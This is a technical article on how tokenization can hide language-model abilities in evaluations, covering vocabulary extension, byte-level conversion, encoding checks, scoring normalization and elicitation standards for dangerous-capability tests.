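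The pieces appeared only intermittently, and the method can show only tokens in the vocabulary. The models were trained mainly on English, and a model with more Hindi data might not behave this way. Even so, the two studies are compatible, because a model can represent the same meaning for both scripts and still have separate units for recognizing and writing each one.

### When Latin script helps

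Writing text in Latin letters, which every vocabulary contains, does not always get around poor tokenization. GPT-4o and Qwen did worse on romanized messages, and in *TokSuite* romanizing Farsi did more harm than adding vowel marks, with an average drop of 0.55. However, latent romanization seems to support romanizing the input, and Saji and colleagues cite earlier work in which doing so improved results on multilingual tasks.

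ByT5 reads text as bytes, and a Latin letter takes one byte while a Persian letter takes two. It therefore needs fewer tokens per letter for romanized Farsi, yet its drop was 0.61. GPT-2's tokenizer was designed for English and splits Farsi into almost five tokens per word, and GPT-2's drop was also 0.61. Both models had learned to read Farsi in its own script during training, however many tokens it took, and using fewer tokens did not help them with a spelling they had rarely seen.

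Romanization can also remove information. *TokSuite* tested Chinese in Pinyin without tone marks, and the average drop was 0.60. Chinese has many words that differ only in tone, and many more that sound exactly alike but have different characters. No tokenizer could restore those distinctions, so part of the drop is not caused by tokenization. Romanized Farsi usually adds information by spelling out vowels that the native script omits, but the models still did badly on it.

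*Benchmarking Linguistic Adaptation in Comparable-Sized LLMs* (Rimal and Rimal, 2026) reports that three models with seven or eight billion parameters failed to produce romanized Nepali, which is Nepali written in Latin letters. All three produced it after fine-tuning about 1% of their parameters on 9,000 examples. However, the untuned models received no examples or general instructions, and half of the test questions had English instructions. The prompts may not have made clear which language and script to answer in, and a sentence specifying both might have prevented some of the failures.

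Romanization is most promising when the vocabulary lacks tokens for the native script and the model was trained on the language in Latin letters. For a model like GPT-4o, which has tokens for Devanagari and was trained on plenty of Hindi in that script, converting romanized Hindi to Devanagari makes more sense.

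## Replacing the tokenizer of a trained model

Retyping a question in another script gives a model familiar tokens, but the spelling may be unfamiliar. Adding tokens to the vocabulary avoids that problem because the text stays the same. It also works where retokenization can't, as with Gujarati in Qwen 3.

Suppose an evaluator freezes a network's weights, adds tokens for common Gujarati words, and finds that the score on a history exam rises. Ordinary fine-tuning might have added knowledge of history to the weights, but here they did not change, so the knowledge behind the extra correct answers must already have been in them.

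Every new token needs a vector, and vectors can store information. In the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, each vector has 2,048 numbers, so a thousand new tokens add about two million numbers. If researchers set these by training on text that contains the answers, the knowledge may be in the new vectors rather than in the original network. Even if the model does better with the new tokenizer, an untried prompt might have worked as well with the old one.

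### Adding a token to a frozen model

The first step is to choose strings that occur often and that the tokenizer splits. Many developers train a second tokenizer on text in the new language and add whatever tokens the first one lacks. Purason, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words*, show why this wastes vocabulary space. If the old merges turn "information" into inform·ation, adding the tokens "infor" and "mation" changes nothing, because the tokenizer never builds them. Across 70 languages, between 3.6% and 10.5% of the tokens added this way were unreachable. Purason and colleagues instead continue the original BPE training on the new text, so every new token is built from pieces the tokenizer produces. The older method needed up to 9.6% more tokens on average than theirs to encode the same text.

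The new token then needs a vector. The simplest choice is the average of the vectors for the old pieces, but this works badly when the pieces have little to do with the word. A tokenizer may split "palatable" into pal·at·able, and none of those pieces suggests taste. The network works out the meaning in its later layers. Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025), in *Token Distillation*, therefore look for a vector that affects the rest of the sentence in the same way as the old pieces did. For "a palatable wine", they run the frozen model on both versions:

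- a · pal · at · able · wine
- a · palatable · wine

They compare the model's internal state at "wine" in the two runs and adjust only the new vector e, so as to reduce

‖h_new(e) − h_old‖²,

the squared distance between the two states. They average this over all the positions after the new token, in up to 25 example sentences. The "a" doesn't count, because it comes before the word and the model reads from left to right. Preparing 2,500 tokens took less than ten minutes on one GPU.

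The last step is to run the same test with the old and new tokens and compare the outputs. Problems can arise if the model has to write the new tokens as well as read them. Churchill and Skiena (2026) point out in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* that the old pieces are still available, so a word's probability can be split between its old and new spellings. Suppose the model used to give 60% probability to the first piece of the right word and 40% to a wrong word. If the 60% is now split into 35% for the new token and 25% for the old piece, the wrong word becomes the most likely choice. Using the new tokens only for input avoids this.

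### Copying the old tokens' behaviour

Dobler and colleagues tested their method on English medical questions, using eight models of three to eight billion parameters. The average score was 66.5 with the original tokens and 64.6 with the new tokens and their method. Averaging the vectors of the old pieces gave 60.8, and using random vectors gave 57.5. The method kept most of the models' ability, but none of the eight scored higher than it had with its original tokens.

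This result is weak evidence about whether splitting medical terms hides knowledge. If the method worked perfectly, the internal states after the new token would equal those after the old pieces, and the model would give the same answers. Any knowledge the model couldn't use with the old tokens would stay unusable. To do better than the old tokens, the new vectors need a different training target, such as predicting the next word in ordinary text. Dobler and colleagues also tried that, still adjusting only the new vectors, and the average was 63.0. They used at most 25 short snippets per token, which may have been too few.

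Models have also scored slightly lower after larger vocabulary extensions. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) added more than 80,000 Ukrainian tokens to the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. After a few GPU-hours of training, the model averaged 77.27 on tasks that involve choosing an answer, compared with 78.18 before. Such short training can't have taught the model most of what it needed for those tasks, so nearly all of that score reflects earlier knowledge, which the model could already access with the old tokens.

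### Tokens for missing characters

Churchill and Skiena studied languages with much worse tokenization. They define a language's tokenization premium as the number of tokens in a sentence divided by the number in its English translation, averaged over 997 sentences. With Llama 3's tokenizer, the premium was 2.56 for Hindi, 5.85 for Bengali and 15.13 for Shan, a language of Myanmar. With GPT-4o's, the premiums were 1.59, 1.72 and 8.10.

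Churchill and Skiena's figure for T5 on simplified Chinese, a premium of only 0.29, is misleading. It almost certainly comes from unknown tokens, as with multilingual BERT on Odia. Churchill and Skiena presume that T5's vocabulary includes many Chinese characters, but they counted just ten three-byte characters of any kind in it, and common Chinese characters all take three bytes.

To lower the premium, they gave Llama 3.2 1B a new token for each character its vocabulary lacked, in 12 languages: Amharic, Armenian, Bengali, traditional Chinese, Hebrew, Hindi, Shan, Tamil, Telugu, Urdu, Vietnamese and Yiddish. They ran each character's old tokens through the frozen model to a chosen layer, averaged the resulting states, and estimated which single input vector would produce a similar state. They then ran whole sentences with the old tokens and again with the new ones, and compared the averaged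 final states by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

Averaging the pieces' vectors without running the model was the simplest method and the best on average. The mean similarity was 0.81, ranging from 0.62 for Amharic to 0.98 for Chinese. Averaging ignores the order of the pieces and makes it harder to distinguish characters that share some pieces, such as the Kannada letters ಕ and ನ, which share two of their three bytes. Using the states after the first layer raised the similarity for Amharic to 0.77 but lowered the overall mean to 0.72.

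Churchill and Skiena don't report how much shorter the sentences became. In Bengali, 84% of the tokens in the new encoding were new. If each new token replaced two old ones, the sentences became about 46% shorter.

They don't report accuracy on any task either. They acknowledge that high similarity means little by itself, since a model might produce similar states for all sentences. The procedure added no knowledge to the network because it didn't train it, but without test questions it couldn't reveal any hidden knowledge.

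### Swapping the whole vocabulary

In the clearest case of a vocabulary hiding an ability, replacing a model's vocabulary made the model worse. Goddard and Fernandes Neto (2025), in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, gave one model another model's vocabulary without any training. Tokens in both vocabularies kept their vectors. For each other token, they approximated the donor model's vector as a weighted sum of up to 64 shared tokens' vectors, then applied the same weights to the receiving model's vectors for those same shared tokens. In a smaller example with eight shared tokens, the vector for the Chinese word 专家 ("expert") is roughly 0.166 × "experts" + 0.163 × "expert", plus six smaller terms.

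MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems:

| Model | New vocabulary from | Digits per token | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo, 12B | Llama 3 | one → up to three | 64.5% → 62.2% | 55.9% → 14.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | Mistral NeMo | one in both | 72.0% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 78.0% |

Someone who received only the altered NeMo model would measure 14.6% and might conclude that it was bad at maths. Restoring the old vocabulary would bring the score back to 55.9% without changing anything else in the network, so the model still had the ability but the new tokens kept it from using it.

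The drop may have occurred because NeMo had never seen digits in groups, because the vectors for those groups were only approximations, or both. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. The Qwen result suggests that approximate vectors for ordinary words do little harm to maths, but it involves a different model. Goddard and Fernandes Neto also didn't try instructing the model to rewrite each number with spaces between its digits. Since Llama 3's vocabulary includes single digits, this might have recovered much of the loss, as commas did for GPT-3.5.

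### Converting a model to bytes

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, went further and cut the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B, an Alibaba model with 27 billion parameters, from 248,320 entries to 384. The new vocabulary consists of the 256 byte values, special tokens and spare slots. The model already had a vector for each byte, but it had hardly used these vectors for Chinese, because the old tokenizer handled 99.4% of Chinese characters without splitting them into single bytes.

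They then trained all the language model's weights for about 179 hours on eight GPUs, using 4.77 gigabytes of Chinese and English text. Wikipedia articles made up 54% of it, and most of the rest was dictionary material that the original model had rephrased. Training all the weights could have taught the model new abilities, but the small amount of text limits how much it could have learned. Without reasoning, its score on competition maths problems went from 92.8% to 93.6%, and its score on a broad exam went from 79.4% to 78.1%. Encyclopedia articles and dictionary entries can hardly have taught the model competition maths from nothing, so it must have kept that ability and learned to use it through bytes.

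Zhang and colleagues tested both versions in 22 other languages, where there had been no such practice. The tasks in each language were to copy a sentence exactly, translate a sentence from Chinese, and name a capital city. The last column counts the languages in which the translation and the capital-city answer were almost entirely in the right script and didn't get stuck in a loop.

| Model | Reasoning | Copied exactly | Capital correct | Usable output |
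|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | off | 22 | 22 | 21 |
| Original | on | 21 | 22 | 22 |
| Byte version | off | 22 | 13 | 11 |
| Byte version | on | 22 | 14 | 13 |

The byte version could copy text in every script, but in about half the languages it couldn't write usable text of its own. In Hindi, it gave the capital of India as "Hindi". To copy text, the model has to tell the bytes apart and put them in the right order, but to answer a question it also has to connect them to its existing knowledge, and the training covered that only in Chinese and English.

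Zhang and colleagues plausibly attribute the missing languages to data, but they didn't train on those languages to check. They also describe the split as one between scripts, although Arabic survived without reasoning while Ukrainian and Indonesian didn't. With one sentence or question per task, the result for any single language could be a fluke. Both versions had the same output limit in tokens, which left the byte version room for much less text, especially in scripts with three-byte letters.

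Some of the lost ability was still in the weights. Turning reasoning on restored usable output in Greek, Korean, Ukrainian and Indonesian without further training, though Arabic and Vietnamese got worse. Partway through the training, Zhang and colleagues asked the model in Chinese about 12 technical terms, such as "gradient descent". It answered six correctly, and all 12 when the question also gave the English term in brackets. It evidently knew about the other six terms but couldn't retrieve that knowledge from the Chinese bytes. At that stage it couldn't give the Chinese name for any of the 12 English terms, but by the end of training it could give all of them. This improvement is harder to interpret, because the training text may have retaught some of the names.

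Converting the model to bytes made spelling easier. Without reasoning, its score on CUTE, a set of English letter and word tasks, rose from 75.2% to 84.0%. But the original model scored 89.4% with reasoning, so it could avoid most of these errors even with the old tokens. The conversion also destroyed some knowledge. Accuracy at choosing a Chinese character with the same pronunciation fell from 96.5% to 57.5%. With reasoning, the converted model reached only 88%, compared with 99% for the original. Some of that knowledge was probably stored in the vectors that Zhang and colleagues deleted.

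### Bolmo

In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted Olmo 3, a fully open model with seven billion parameters, more gently. Bolmo reads bytes, but a small added network groups them into pieces much like the old tokens before they reach the main network. In the first stage, the main network stayed frozen while the added parts were trained to imitate the old tokenizer on text equivalent to 9.8 billion tokens. In the second stage, all the weights were trained on another 39.3 billion tokens, or about 173 gigabytes, roughly 36 times as much text as in the Qwen conversion.

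Bolmo scored 78.6% on CUTE, up from 56.9% for the original Olmo 3. Much of the gain probably came from the training text, which included 75 million tokens of exercises modelled on CUTE, though not its actual questions. Access to bytes isn't enough, since three other byte models, trained from scratch, scored between 50.8% and 54.2%, below the original Olmo 3. But bytes do seem to help with learning, because Bolmo also beat a version of Olmo 3 that had continued training on the same text. Bolmo did worse than the original on GSM8K, scoring 68.0% compared with 73.1%.

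A smaller experiment with Bolmo is better evidence about hidden abilities. Minixhofer and colleagues took a version of Olmo 3 further trained to follow instructions, subtracted the base model's weights, and added the differences to the matching layers of Bolmo. Without further training, Bolmo's score on an instruction-following test rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, about the same as the tuned Olmo 3 (66.9%). The skill Olmo 3 had learned entirely through ordinary tokens worked just as well in a model that reads bytes. Bolmo's main network still receives pieces that closely match the old tokens, which made the transfer easier.

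### Reading text as pictures

Another way to get around the vocabulary is to render the text as images. In *Overcoming Vocabulary Constraints with Pixel-level Fallback*, Lotz, Setiawan and colleagues (2025) turn each word into a row of small images, each showing two neighbouring characters. An added network with 92 million parameters converts these images into one vector, which the language model receives in place of the word's usual tokens.

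They tested this on translation into English, using small models trained mostly on English. The new network first learned from pairs of translated sentences while the language model stayed frozen, and then both trained together, with limited changes to the language model. The ordinary versions also received fine-tuning on translation. The scores are chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100:

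| Model | Hindi: tokens → pixels | Russian: tokens → pixels | Thai: tokens → pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 360M | 53.2 → 56.8 | 53.9 → 56.0 | 36.5 → 48.6 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7B | 56.8 → 59.0 | 57.0 → 57.8 | 40.4 → 52.1 |

The claim that a 360-million-parameter model can beat an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters holds clearly for Thai, where the smaller model scored 48.6 and the larger one 40.4. The two tied on Hindi, and the larger model did better on Russian. The smaller model also had 92 million extra parameters.

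Most of the improvement probably came from training the picture-reading network. It started with random weights and learned from many translated sentences, so it could learn what Hindi and Thai words mean in English and pass that on to the language model. The language model contributed its ability to write English. In a separate Hindi test, Lotz and colleagues kept the language model frozen throughout and trained only the added network. The score was 43.8 with the smaller language model and 51.8 with the larger one. Since the added network was the same size both times, the eight-point difference must come mainly from what the larger language model already knew.

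Lotz and colleagues also tried ordinary vocabulary extension, using a new 32,000-entry tokenizer for each language and random starting vectors for the added tokens. All three models, including one with 3.8 billion parameters, did worse than with their original tokenizers. The smallest model's score on Hindi fell from 53.2 to 48.3. Lotz and colleagues attribute this to too little training for the new vectors, so a failed attempt to add tokens is poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

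## How to tell a tokenizer ceiling from missing knowledge

Extending a vocabulary takes time, and an evaluator can learn a good deal beforehand without doing so:

1. Record the exact bytes and tokens that the model receives.
2. Count tokens per word, unknown tokens and byte tokens for each script.
3. Ask the same questions in two encodings.
4. Try the best available prompts in the weaker encoding.
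5. Fine-tune the model on unrelated questions in the weaker encoding and test it again.

Recording and counting take minutes if the software exposes its tokens. Fine-tuning needs access to the weights, or a developer who offers it as a service.

### Recording what the model receives

The record has to come from the software that runs the model during the test, because that software may not tokenize text as the developer intended. Qwen 2's reference tokenizer converts text to NFC, and a Hugging Face test file, *test tokenization qwen2*, checks this. Many people instead run Qwen models with llama.cpp. In a May 2026 copy of its tokenizer code, *llama vocab*, BERT-style tokenizers convert text to NFD, but BPE tokenizers such as Qwen's split the raw text into chunks without normalizing it first.

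The French word *répondre* ("to answer") shows what happens without the conversion:

| | Composed (NFC) | Decomposed (NFD) |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes | 72 C3 A9 70 6F 6E 64 72 65 | 72 65 CC 81 70 6F 6E 64 72 65 |
| Chunks, Qwen 2 rules | the whole word | "re", then the accent with "pondre" |
| Chunks, Qwen 3.5 rules | the whole word | the whole word |

The accent splits the decomposed word under the Qwen 2 rules, as it does with "résumé" in GPT-2. The Qwen 3.5 rules treat combining marks like letters, so they keep the word together, though its tokens may still differ from those of the composed word.

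llama.cpp's file format has standard settings for a tokenizer's vocabulary and merges, but none for a Unicode normalizer. A file can also carry a full copy of the Hugging Face tokenizer, but only some programs can use it. According to the format's documentation, *gguf.md*, llama.cpp's tokenizer "may have lower accuracy than the original tokenizer". llama.cpp changes often, so an evaluator should check the version in use.

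If the software converts everything to NFC, composed and decomposed questions produce the same tokens, so comparing them can't reveal a difference. If it skips a conversion that the model's developer specified, its users do get worse answers on decomposed text, but the model might do fine with its proper tokenizer. The evaluator can check by running the test questions through both the software's tokenizer and the proper one and comparing the token IDs. In llama.cpp, *test tokenizer random* makes this comparison on random text.

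The evaluator should also decode the tokens and compare the result with the original text. When llama.cpp's BPE code finds no token for a character or for one of its bytes, it leaves that byte out without adding an unknown token, so a count of zero unknown tokens doesn't prove that the whole question reached the model. This should be rare, because most BPE vocabularies contain all 256 bytes. Hugging Face's *Components* explains that the company's library tracks which part of the original text each token came from, even after normalization, which helps locate a problem.

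The evaluator should count tokens separately for each script. A short Kannada question inside a long English prompt may take fifteen tokens per word while the average for the whole prompt looks normal. Byte-level tokenizers often don't mark their byte tokens, so the evaluator should count tokens that contain only part of a character. These counts only show where to look, because, as *Tokenization is Killing our Multilingual LLM Dream* points out, fertility (the average number of tokens per word) doesn't show whether the tokenizer splits words in sensible places.

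### Asking each question in two encodings

Suppose an evaluator has 200 French questions, all with accented letters, and asks each one in NFC and in NFD. The software doesn't normalize its input. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Right in NFD | Wrong in NFD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in NFC | 122 | 28 | 150 |
| Wrong in NFC | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

The model gets 20 fewer questions right in NFD, a loss of 10 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain this. It ignores the 164 questions with the same result in both encodings and looks only at the 36 that changed. If the encoding made no difference, about 18 should have changed in each direction. The statistic is

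(28 − 8)² / (28 + 8) = 400/36 ≈ 11.1.

Values above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 11.1 about once in a thousand. Comparing 150 with 130 as if they came from two separate sets of questions would give only 4.8. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it removes the variation in how hard the questions are. The 95% confidence interval for the size of the loss is still wide, at roughly 9 to 31 questions.

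The eight questions that the model got right only in NFD are probably lucky guesses or answers that could have gone either way, and a similar number of the 28 may be flukes too. The evaluator can therefore estimate a net loss of 20 questions but can't identify which 20, and shouldn't read too much into any single item.

Small edits often change many answers without changing the score. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents a tool for making altered copies of test questions and reports that swapping easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", barely changed any model's accuracy but changed about fifty of each model's answers. A useful control is therefore a third version of the questions with a trivial edit, such as a few doubled spaces. If that version also loses 20 answers, the model is sensitive to small edits in general and the accents are not a special problem.

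The NFC and NFD forms of a text are an unusually good pair for comparison because Unicode defines them as the same text. Tran had to use a language model to judge whether edits preserved meaning, and the model classified only 74% of the pairs with word-level edits as having the same meaning. Tran's catalogue of 68 edits doesn't include switching between NFC and NFD, but Python's normalization function can convert text from one to the other.

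### Prompting and fine-tuning

With this pair, an evaluator who only wants good answers can convert everything to NFC and stop. The remaining steps matter when the evaluator wants to know whether prompting could have recovered the loss, or when an encoding has no exact conversion.

Suppose the best prompt raises the NFD score from 130 to 138. The recovery share is then

(138 − 130) / (150 − 130) = 8/20 = 40%.

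This figure is much less certain than it looks. The eight extra answers are a net change, and if the prompt fixed 13 questions and spoiled five, McNemar's statistic is only 64/18 ≈ 3.6, which chance could explain. The original loss is also uncertain, and the share recovered would be 26% if the loss was 31 answers but 89% if it was nine. A better way to get a range is to draw 200 questions at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recompute the share, thousands of times over, which keeps all the results for a question together.

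The evaluator should also choose the prompt on a different set of questions, because with 50 prompts to choose from, one is likely to do well on these 200 by luck. The evaluator should run the same prompt in NFC too. If the NFC score rises from 150 to 158, the prompt has improved the model's answers in general, and the gap is still 20 questions.

Next, the evaluator fine-tunes the model on other French questions in NFD, whose answers give no help with the test. The NFD score rises to 148, a recovery share of 18/20 = 90%. The two answers still missing could easily be chance. Three controls help to interpret the rise:

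- **The same training in NFC.** If this also raises the NFD score to 148, the model probably learned something general, such as the expected form of the answers.
- **An NFC test after the NFD training.** A rise here would again suggest a general improvement.
- **Questions about invented people and places.** The model can't know these answers, so its score should stay at the level of guessing. A rise would mean that the training leaked answers or taught it to exploit the wording of the questions.

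If the controls come out well, most of the 18 recovered answers were already in the model, and the prompts elicited only about eight of them. That is good evidence of a tokenizer ceiling for the prompts the evaluator tried. An untried prompt might still reach 148, because the text reached the model with nothing erased.

The 42 questions that the model got wrong in both encodings are the best candidates for missing knowledge. Even for these questions, the evidence is limited to the two encodings and the prompts tested.

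### Scripts without a good encoding

This method depends on having one encoding that the model reads well. Odia has none in Mistral's Tekken tokenizer, and switching between NFC and NFD won't supply the missing tokens. The evaluator has to compare the Odia score with something less similar:

| Substitute | What a much higher score would suggest | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| The same questions in another script | The model knows many of the facts and can follow the language | Spelling may be less familiar, and transliteration can add or remove information |
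| An English translation | The model knows many of the facts | The language, and any clues or errors from the translator |
| New Odia tokens with the network frozen | The network could use the facts once it could read the text | The new vectors may have learned some Odia, or even some answers |
| Another model with Odia tokens | People can write a model that answers these questions in Odia | Training data, size and everything else about the model |

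Suppose the model correctly answers 60 of 200 questions in Odia and 140 in English (also invented numbers). It knows many of the facts, but it may do badly in Odia because of the tokens or because it has read very little Odia. Fine-tuning on Odia questions can't easily separate these causes, because it would teach the encoding and the language at the same time. In the French example, the NFC score had already shown that the model could read French, so NFD training mainly had to teach it the encoding.

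A low score with a substitute is even harder to interpret, because the substitute's weaknesses could explain it. Different substitutes have different weaknesses, so agreement among several is more convincing than any one result. Adding new tokens to a frozen network comes closest to isolating the tokenizer's effect.

Fine-tuning can also introduce encoding errors. *Tokenization Gotchas* describes a case where a training program and a model's chat template differed by one space near the start of a prompt, so the opening bracket became token 518 in one and 29961 in the other. An evaluator who trains on one version and tests on the other may underestimate what the training achieved, so the token record should cover the training data too.

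### Scoring programs that reject correct answers

Sometimes the model answers correctly but the scoring program marks the answer wrong. A bug report to Moodle, an online learning platform, describes two students who both typed *répondre* but received different marks because one é was encoded as a single character and the other as an e followed by a combining accent. The Unicode Consortium says that programs should always treat such strings as equal.

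The same problem affected research on Livonian, a Finnic language of Latvia. *Tencent AI Lab* (2022), a paper on a translation system, found that a Livonian dataset mixed different encodings of the same characters. The model's tokenizer applied NFKC normalization, so its output often didn't match the reference translations byte for byte. Normalizing the references raised the score considerably, with no change to the model.

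The rules for splitting answers into words can matter more than Unicode forms. Many tests give partial credit with F1, which combines the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer with the share of the reference's words that the model gave. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program that splits on spaces treats 北京 ("Beijing") and 北京市 ("Beijing City") as unrelated words and gives no credit. Comparing characters instead gives an F1 of 0.8.

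*XHotpotQA* (2026), a test of questions that require combining facts, scored the outputs of three models with and without Unicode normalization and the splitting of Chinese, Japanese and Thai into characters. Together, these changes raised average F1 by about three points, with gains of 22 to 26 points in Chinese, 24 to 29 in Japanese and 14 to 17 in Thai. The share of exact matches barely changed, so differences in Unicode form probably caused little of the gain. Anyone who used the old scores to compare languages would have greatly underestimated the models in these three.

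Normalizing too much causes the opposite error. In *Whisper's evaluated metrics are kind of wrong for a bunch of languages*, thennal10 criticizes the scoring code for OpenAI's speech recognition system, which has a function that deletes many combining marks, including some Indic vowel signs. The function would turn the Hindi फूल (*phūl*, "flower") into फल (*phal*, "fruit"), so either word would be accepted for the other.

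Normalizing both the answer and the reference to NFC avoids these errors in most tests. NFKC is riskier because, as *TokSuite* notes, a tokenizer that applies it loses superscripts. If a model copies x² as x2 for this reason, applying NFKC to the reference would also turn its x² into x2, so the test would mark the copy correct and hide the loss.

### Answer labels and spaces

In many multiple-choice tests, the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the next token being A, B, C or D. Published studies and testing software differ on whether the prompt includes the space before the letter. If it does, the evaluator looks for the token "D", which is number 35 in Llama 3.1. If the prompt ends at the colon, the evaluator looks for " D" with a space, which is number 423.

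*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared them on 15 models with MMLU, the multiple-choice exam on many subjects. All 15 scored higher when the space was part of the letter's token, and McNemar's test found the difference significant for 13 of them. Most gains were under three points, but they were enough to change which model came first:

| Model | Space in the prompt | Space in the letter's token |
|---|---|---|
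| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3% | 82.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Hindi questions | 41.8% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chinese questions | 47.6% | 51.9% |

On another test, Qwen 2.5 72B gained 11.7 points, probably because "Answer: D" normally ends with the single token " D", so a prompt that ends with a separate space creates a token sequence that was rare in the model's training data.

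The choice also affects comparisons between languages. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between English and Chinese is 13.9 points when the space is in the prompt and 12.0 when it is in the letter's token. Almost two points of the larger gap may therefore come from where the space is, rather than from weaker knowledge in Chinese.

Solved examples didn't remove the effect, but when Llama 3.1 8B reasoned before answering, the difference shrank to half a point and was no longer significant. This can mislead an evaluator who is testing prompts as a remedy, because a reasoning prompt might raise the score in a badly tokenized language partly by making the answer letter easier to extract, without helping the model read the question. This is easier to notice if the evaluator uses the same label convention everywhere and runs every prompt in both encodings.

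### Prompts that end inside a token

A trailing space is one way a prompt can end partway through a token. If a prompt ends with "natural language processin", the obvious next letter is "g". But " processing" is a single token in Llama 3.2, so the sequence " process", "in", "g" almost never appeared in training, and the model gives "g" a probability of only 0.002.

English prompts rarely end in the middle of a word, but in some languages a prompt can end with a complete word and still stop inside a token. For example, the Chinese 是一个 ("is a") can be one token, so a prompt that ends after 是 ("is") cuts it in two. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, measured how often this could happen with seven tokenizers. In Chinese, between 14% and 25% of word boundaries fell inside a token. In German, between 3% and 38% of the boundaries between parts of compound words did.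 In code, the figure was above 50% for most tokenizers.

To measure the harm, they gave models a sentence or program, asked for an exact copy, and supplied the beginning of the copy. They tested only places where a boundary fell inside a token. The results for Qwen3-32B were:

| How the copy began | Chinese | German | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped inside a token | 15.4% | 16.4% | 5.1% |
| Cut back to the start of that token | 93.9% | 89.5% | 88.5% |
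| Stopped inside a token, with token healing | 99.1% | 83.2% | 94.1% |
| Stopped inside a token, with ByteSampler | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full text was in the prompt, so missing knowledge can't explain the low scores. Larger models did no better. Xu and colleagues suggest that these models have learned the tokenizer's patterns more thoroughly and assign a lower probability to "g" after those pieces.

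Token healing removes the last token of the prompt and has the model generate a replacement that matches the removed text. It can fail when the problem goes back more than one token. ByteSampler considers every valid token sequence that covers the prompt's text, so there is no need to guess how far back to go, and it needed only about one extra step of computation per prompt. Both methods change how the software generates text without changing the model's weights.

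Chat models mostly avoid this problem because special tokens separate the user's message from the reply. It matters more for base models, code completion and tests that supply the beginning of an answer. *Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion* (2024) reported significant drops on both code and language tests when prompts ended this way. An evaluator can check for the problem by tokenizing the prompt alone, then with the correct answer attached. If the prompt's tokens change when the answer is attached, the test has forced a token break where there normally wouldn't be one.

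## What a low score proves in a capability evaluation

A test that ends a prompt in the middle of a token makes a model look less capable than it is. On a public leaderboard, this leads to an unfair ranking. It can matter more in a safety evaluation, because developers use low scores as evidence that a model can't help anyone cause severe harm.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind reasons from such scores, in an argument called an inability safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Developers can't let a model help build a real weapon, so they choose substitute tasks that should need similar abilities, such as a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. If the model does badly on these tasks, the developer may decide that it needs no special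 safeguards. A badly run test could lead a developer to release a dangerous model without those safeguards.

Evaluators use elicitation to avoid this mistake. Shah and colleagues cite a cybersecurity test on which tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised performance by up to 20 times. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, elicitation can improve a model as much as training it with five to twenty times more computing power.

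### How much elicitation the standards require

Shah and colleagues think the right score is the one a model could reach with as much fine-tuning, prompting and extra computation as a motivated bad actor would use. They admit that this standard gives no clear stopping point, since there is always some way to improve a score, and they leave open how much effort is enough. It would be cautious to put in more effort than any attacker, but they think this would probably waste time that could go to other safety work.

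The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, applies to the most advanced models. Developers who sign it must use state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches the skills of people who might misuse the model and reflects how they expect customers to use it. The Code's examples of elicitation include tools, more computation per answer, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. Evaluation teams must also have enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores.

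METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a practical test of whether elicitation was adequate. In a protocol from METR (2024), the question is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the score. The accompanying guidelines from METR (2024) sort failures by how easily someone could fix them:

| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the task instructions | Fixes it and reruns the task, or counts the run as a success |
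| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Tries to fix it on practice tasks, then counts any failures that remain |
| Tradeoff | The model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either treats it as spurious, or fixes it on practice tasks and counts what remains |

Afterwards, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR called its recommendations "reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

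*Best Practice* (2026) offers more recent advice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies representing nine countries and the EU. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions to tune prompts and other settings and keeping the rest for the final score. Its list of settings includes the randomness of the output, the amount of reasoning, the company that runs the model, and the safeguards, but not the encoding of the questions. Some of its other advice would help to catch encoding errors, such as keeping full records of the model's inputs, comparing results with the developer's published scores, and watching for faulty chat templates. However, a record of the text alone wouldn't show how the tokenizer split it. The document also doesn't cover how to interpret results.

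Developers differ in how much they disclose about elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight of them. Anthropic reported revising its prompts after studying failures in tests on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and Google DeepMind reported allowing 10 to 50 attempts at cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI reported using versions of GPT-5 that don't refuse requests, but its system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, did not specify which tests used them. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Among these companies' models, Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 and GLM-4.6 have downloadable weights, so anyone can try elicitation methods that the developer didn't.

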